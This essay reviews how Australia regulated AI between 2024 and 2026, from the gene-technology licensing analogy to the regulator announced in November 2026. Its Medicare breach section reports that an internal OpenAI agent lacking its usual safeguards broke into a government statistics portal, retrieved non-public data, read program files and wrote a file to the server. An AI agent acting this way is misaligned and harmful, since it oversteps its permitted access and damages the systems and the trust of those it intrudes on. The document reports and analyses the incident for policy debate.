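The researcher applies to the Gene Technology Regulator, whose office prepares its own plan, usually 40 to 80 pages long, for assessing and managing the risks. The office must consult a committee of scientific experts. It can also ask a second committee about ethics and community concerns, and it typically invites comments from the public. It grants a licence, with conditions, only if it is satisfied that the applicant can manage the risks to people and the environment, and it does not consider the economic benefits.

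Routine laboratory methods in gene technology are exempt from licensing if they meet set conditions, and committees inside universities and companies assess other low-risk work. Powles and Yusoff used these lighter categories to answer the objection that AI is already too widespread to regulate. They argued that gene technology is widespread too, and the regulator still monitors all of it.

The law also applies from the moment someone starts to modify an organism, which Yusoff calls a "process trigger". The EU's AI Act mostly has a "product trigger", which means it applies when a system is about to go on the market. For AI, a process trigger would mean supervising how companies train their models. The proposals paper took a small step in that direction by proposing to make companies tell the government when they train large models that might develop dangerous abilities. The department had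 also mentioned gene technology as a field in which rules already apply to developers.

The comparison with gene technology has limits. Powles and Yusoff count a little over 200 institutions accredited to work with gene technology, while Given cites a poll in which 90% of Australian workers used AI tools for daily tasks. A regulator could not write a 40-page plan for each of those uses. It would have to exempt nearly all of them, and then answer Given's question about where to draw the line. Most leading models also come from overseas, so an Australian regulator could block their sale in Australia but could not supervise their training.

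The harms also differ. Scientists can study in a laboratory whether a modified virus spreads, but whether an AI model discriminates may depend on which employer uses it and who applies for the job. The gene technology scheme is also slow to change. Its latest major review began in 2017, five years before ChatGPT appeared, and the resulting legislation was still unfinished in 2025. Yusoff treats the scheme's long public consultation as a strength, but a similar delay in regulating AI would do much more harm.

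Powles and Yusoff ended by claiming that strict regulation had saved innovation in gene technology, but their only evidence was the scheme's good reputation. A regulator that ignores benefits can also do harm, for instance by keeping a useful diagnostic tool out of hospitals.

Yusoff's later article makes a narrower and more convincing case. It focuses on AI in health care, where developers often run laboratory studies and clinical trials much like those for genetically modified treatments, so a regulator would have evidence to examine before deciding. Licensing might also suit the training of the most powerful models, which only a few companies can afford, but the governments of the countries where these companies work are best placed to require it.

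## Australia drops the guardrails, then announces a regulator, 2025 to 2026

The Australian government published its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025 and dropped the mandatory guardrails it had proposed 15 months earlier. In November 2026, after an OpenAI model broke into a government website, the government announced different binding rules. In the months between, several Conversation authors argued that existing laws were not enough.

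### The National AI Plan

The Australian Government's *Keep Australians safe*, a chapter of the plan, explains why ministers thought Australia could rely on its existing laws. Those laws are "largely technology-neutral", so they can apply to a harm whether or not AI caused it. Consumer law, for instance, forbids businesses to mislead customers, whether through a salesperson or a chatbot. Each regulator would keep responsibility for its own field, and ministers would add targeted laws when they found a specific harm. The government thought this would let it respond quickly and give businesses the confidence to adopt AI.

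The government's best evidence was a Treasury review, which found that Australians have the same strong consumer protections for AI products as for traditional ones. The government also pointed to enforceable industry codes on online safety and to criminal penalties for making or sharing sexual deepfakes without consent. A new AI Safety Institute would test models and advise regulators, and regulators would tell the institute about gaps in the law. The government promised not to hesitate to regulate further if necessary.

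The chapter doesn't mention the guardrails or explain why the government changed its mind. In 2024 the industry department had expected sector-by-sector reform to be slow and to make existing gaps worse. Treasury's finding addresses that concern only for consumer law. The plan listed unfinished reviews and reforms in privacy, copyright and health care, so it was too early to say that the laws in those fields were good enough.

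### The gaps that critics named

On the day of the release, Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), in *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, called the decision a "major reversal". The three legal scholars, from the universities of Melbourne and Sydney, thought it made sense given what they saw as the plan's main goal, to attract international investment in data centres. They complained that the plan had little on the water those centres use, and that it offered workers retraining without protecting their existing conditions.

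Their legal objection was to a backlog of unfinished reforms, including privacy, consumer protection, copyright and a "digital duty of care", which would require online services to prevent foreseeable harm. They also listed automated decisions by government, pending since Robodebt, a scheme that used automated calculations to demand welfare repayments many people did not owe. This is a strong criticism because it accepts the government's approach. If Australia relies only on existing laws to regulate AI, it matters more that several of them are out of date.

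Goldenfein and colleagues were less convincing about the motive. A country can regulate how people use AI and still try to attract data centres, because a rule against biased hiring software would bind an Australian employer wherever the software's servers were. The government has since announced strict rules for AI companies while continuing to promote Australia as a place to build.

Weatherall had sat on the temporary expert group that helped the government develop the guardrails. The article does not mention this. She may have declared it in the disclosure statement, but the reprint by the ADM+S Centre, a research centre on automated decision-making, leaves that statement out. Her role does not weaken the point about the backlog, but readers would want to know that she was criticising the loss of a policy she had helped to prepare.

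Two weeks later, The Conversation published Jessica Russ-Smith's *Australia’s national plan says existing laws are enough to regulate AI* (2025), under a headline that ended "This is false hope". She wrote that AI-generated child sexual abuse material was spreading rapidly in Australia and that existing laws were failing the people it harmed. She also cited deepfake fraud and disinformation, and wanted dedicated AI regulation that drew on other countries' frameworks.

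The spread of illegal material suggests that punishing users is not enough, and that duties on the companies that build the tools might help. It does not by itself prove that the law has a gap, since the police may be unable to catch everyone who makes the material. The EU has moved towards such duties by banning AI systems that produce it.

A March 2026 article by Bello y Villarino and Fraser, legal researchers at the University of Sydney and Queensland University of Technology, gave the most detailed account of why old laws fit AI badly. They argued that a person harmed by an AI system may struggle to show who was responsible, because the system is complex, acts with some independence and often cannot be understood even by experts. Judges had done little to settle questions of liability, because there were almost no test cases in negligence, discrimination, consumer or administrative law.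 The rules were also scattered, and the researchers counted at least 21 state and federal policies on government use of AI alone.

They doubted that the government's promise to monitor AI would achieve much without funding and coordination between agencies. They also cited the technology scholar David Collingridge, who argued that a new technology is easy to regulate but nobody can foresee the need, and that by the time the need is obvious, regulation has become slow and expensive. This dilemma is a reason to act early, but it also explains why a government might hesitate to write detailed rules for a technology it cannot predict.

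The headline called the safety plan little more than "a single dot point", which was harsher than the evidence supported. The chapter lists eight actions on harms, although most describe work already under way.

### The Office of AI and the safety priorities

By July 2026 the government's tone had changed. On 14 July, Weatherall wrote in The Conversation about the AI Safety Institute, which was already studying what happens when AI agents interact without supervision. It was also working with CSIRO on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on their users' values and goals. She called the institute a critical step but questioned its budget, which she gave as A$29.4 million over four years. Britain had allocated around A$460 million to its counterpart.

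Britain's spending is unusually high. Weatherall's figures come to about A$11 million a year for Singapore and A$10 million for Canada, compared with a little over A$7 million for Australia. The gap between Australia and the companies is far larger. OpenAI alone spent US$19 billion on research and development in 2025.

The next day Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave a speech on AI at the University of Sydney. According to Inside Story, some in his Labor Party had wanted to minimise regulation and offer legal exemptions to frontier AI companies, while others wanted tight control. Albanese defended a policy of supporting innovation, data centres and regulation together. The Australian Government's *AI in Australia's interests* announced an Office of AI inside the prime minister's department, starting that day, and Australian Standards for AI that Parliament was expected to pass early in 2027.

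The standards dealt mainly with data centres. Operators of large ones would have to underwrite their own new power supply, pay the full cost of connecting to the grid, cut their demand when the grid needed it and use as little water as possible. The government also promised that no company should train AI on Australian creative works without the artist's control.

Rita Matulionyte, an associate professor of law at Macquarie University, called the office and the standards "a good starting point", but thought much more work was needed on misinformation, deepfakes and unsafe health apps. Her article *Australia wants to ‘manage’ AI. What will that look like?* (Matulionyte, 2026) also corrected Albanese's claim that Australia would be the first country to bring AI issues into a single national framework, pointing out that the EU had adopted its AI Act in 2024.

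She judged that Australia's choice of softer standards over mandatory guardrails matched international trends. The EU was weakening its Act, South Korea's law was much less strict than the EU's, and Japan relied on voluntary guidance. Seven months earlier, Goldenfein and colleagues had written that Australia was out of step with other countries, and had named South Korea and Japan among those with rules on AI's risks.

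Both descriptions can be accurate. Goldenfein and colleagues pointed out that many countries have passed AI laws, and Matulionyte pointed out that several of those laws are lenient. Australia still had no AI law, so it was at the lenient end of the trend. Calling its planned standards "softer" also confuses how binding they are with what they cover. The duties on data centres would be legally binding, but they concerned electricity and water and had little to do with how AI treats people.

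A week after the speech, ministers published five priorities in the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*:

- a digital duty of care, which would make AI companies design for safety and deal with potential harm in advance
- a second round of privacy reform
- AI safety at work
- protection from new consumer risks, such as shops that use surveillance to set prices
- a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies.

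Fraser (2026) replied in The Conversation on 22 July that these were mostly old promises. In 2024, the government had committed to the duty of care and to consultation on privacy. A royal commission, a formal public inquiry, had recommended rules for automated decisions in July 2023. The consumer priority puzzled him because Treasury had found nine months earlier that consumer law was basically fit for AI.

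The dates support him, although the ministers had acknowledged the earlier work, describing the priorities in their release as a way to "leverage and accelerate ongoing efforts". Looking again at consumer law can also make sense when companies start using AI in new ways. It was harder to answer his broader complaint that nobody had explained how the five priorities fitted together or what the Office of AI would do about them.

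Fraser also described how the guardrails had disappeared. Ed Husic had led the work as industry minister, and it "evaporated" after Tim Ayres replaced him in May 2025. In February 2026, the government also cancelled a planned permanent body of AI experts after spending 15 months and A$200,000 on setting it up. In March, Fraser and Bello y Villarino had noted that the government dropped the guardrails as President Trump's second term began. Neither article proves a cause, and the change of minister and Trump's return may both have mattered.

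He put the AI Safety Institute's budget at A$29.9 million over four years, slightly above Weatherall's figure, and thought it too small for the range of work expected. He also wanted the institute to have more independence and stronger powers to hold companies to account. He called only the duty of care a possible bright spot, because a general duty could cover many kinds of harm.

### The Medicare portal breach

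Neither Fraser nor the government knew that a serious incident had already happened. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in an internal test. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health research agency, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data, read parts of the site's program files and created a small test file on the server.

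The government has found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, which Medicare keeps on separate systems. In *What does the OpenAI Medicare hack reveal about Australia's cyber security?*, Jha (2026) quotes Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles, who compared the portal's protection to a fence and that of the country's most sensitive information to a fortress. Jha points out that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, is responsible for managing the risks in its own systems, so the breach raises questions about the government's security as well as OpenAI's.

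The delay caused as much anger as the intrusion. Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, calculated that OpenAI took 54 days to discover the breach and another 30 to report it. The company then sent its warning to an inbox for tips from the public, which staff check only once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). The government took nine more days to pass the news to the prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute, which was supposed to monitor AI risks for the rest of government.

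The Conversation covered the breach in September, and VicNews, an Australian news site, reprinted the article on 1 October as *An OpenAI agent hacked Medicare. Will anyone be held responsible?* (2026). It opens with the fact that Medicare manages health data for over 27 million people. The agent had entered only a statistics site, but the headline and opening could make readers fear for their own records.

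OpenAI apologised for the breach, but ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported in November that it was not clear whether any Australian law had been broken. An AI system had acted in a way its developer did not intend, and lawyers could not readily say who, if anyone, was liable, which is close to what Bello y Villarino and Fraser had warned about in March. The breach is the best evidence so far against the government's claim that existing laws were enough, though it concerns computer crime, and the critics had mostly written about other fields.

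### The planned regulator

On 10 November 2026 Albanese announced a new AI safety regulator and legal duties for frontier AI companies operating in Australia. According to White in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, the companies would have to keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment, identify and manage serious risks, and publish their safety frameworks. They would also have to let outsiders evaluate their models, and to tell the government quickly about incidents, including "misaligned behaviour", in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. The regulator could impose significant penalties, but the government has not said how large.

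Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported that the government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered after the breach, including one to consider changes to the criminal law. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a possible "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company's model does harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop. Prosecutors would not need to show that anyone at the company intended the harm. That would narrow the liability gap considerably, but so far agencies have agreed only to examine the idea.

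A search found no Conversation article on the November announcement, though the site may well have published one. Earlier articles still help in judging the announcement, because their writers had said what they thought was missing from the guardrails and from the plan that replaced them.

| | Guardrails proposed in 2024 | Rules announced in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI and of general-purpose models | Frontier AI companies that operate in Australia |
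| Checks on AI systems | Testing and certification, possibly by the company itself | Evaluation by the AI Safety Institute |
| Incidents | Records that outsiders could inspect | Rapid notice to the government |
| Enforcement | Undecided; existing regulators or a new one | A new regulator with financial penalties |
| People affected by AI decisions | A right to know and a way to complain | Nothing announced |

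The new rules are stricter than the guardrails but cover far fewer companies. They would supply two of the four things that Powles and Yusoff had found missing from the guardrails, oversight and consequences, at least for frontier companies. They would also apply while a company is still developing a model, as Australia's gene technology law does for modified organisms. A law that began at a product's release could have missed the agent that entered the Medicare portal, because that agent was internal. The other two missing things are refusal and redress, and nothing announced so far would let the regulator refuse permission for a model or would give an injured person a remedy.

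OpenAI did not know about the June breach for the first 54 days, so a duty to report could not have exposed it during that time. The duty might have eliminated most of the 30-day delay that followed. To shorten the first period, the regulator would have to make companies monitor their own tests more closely. The planned security controls might do this, depending on how the law defines them.

Fraser's request for stronger oversight has partly succeeded. The regulator would have the enforcement powers, and the AI Safety Institute would carry out the evaluations. But the institute is part of the industry department, whose minister also wants to attract AI investment, so it is independent of the companies but not of the government. The government set the institute's budget before giving it this job. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government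 would find people who can do the testing.

Most of the gaps that critics of the National AI Plan had named would remain. An employer could still use a crude program to reject job applicants, because such a program is not frontier AI. The guardrails would have required the employer to tell applicants about the program and let them complain. If the program ran on a frontier model, the model's developer would have duties under the new rules, but the employer would not. Privacy reform, rules for automated government decisions and the duty of care all depend on separate laws. So does help for the victims Russ-Smith wrote about, unless the tools that produce abuse material use frontier models.

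In January 2024, Lisa Given asked who decides which AI counts as high-risk. A similar question now applies to "frontier AI", which, according to ABC News, the government uses to mean whichever models are the most advanced of their day. A model that counts as frontier in 2027 may no longer count two years later, although it would be just as able to break into a website. The law will need either a fixed threshold or a regulator with the power to decide which models count.

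Albanese called Australia a "first mover", but the EU's AI Act already has rules for general-purpose models. His leverage over overseas companies comes from their wish to do business in Australia, so a developer with no customers there could ignore the rules, even if one of its agents broke into an Australian website.

At the start of December 2026, the government had still not introduced the bill. It plans to do so in 2027, but EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reported that the government had set no date. The full review of the breach is also unpublished, and Albanese cited national security as the reason.
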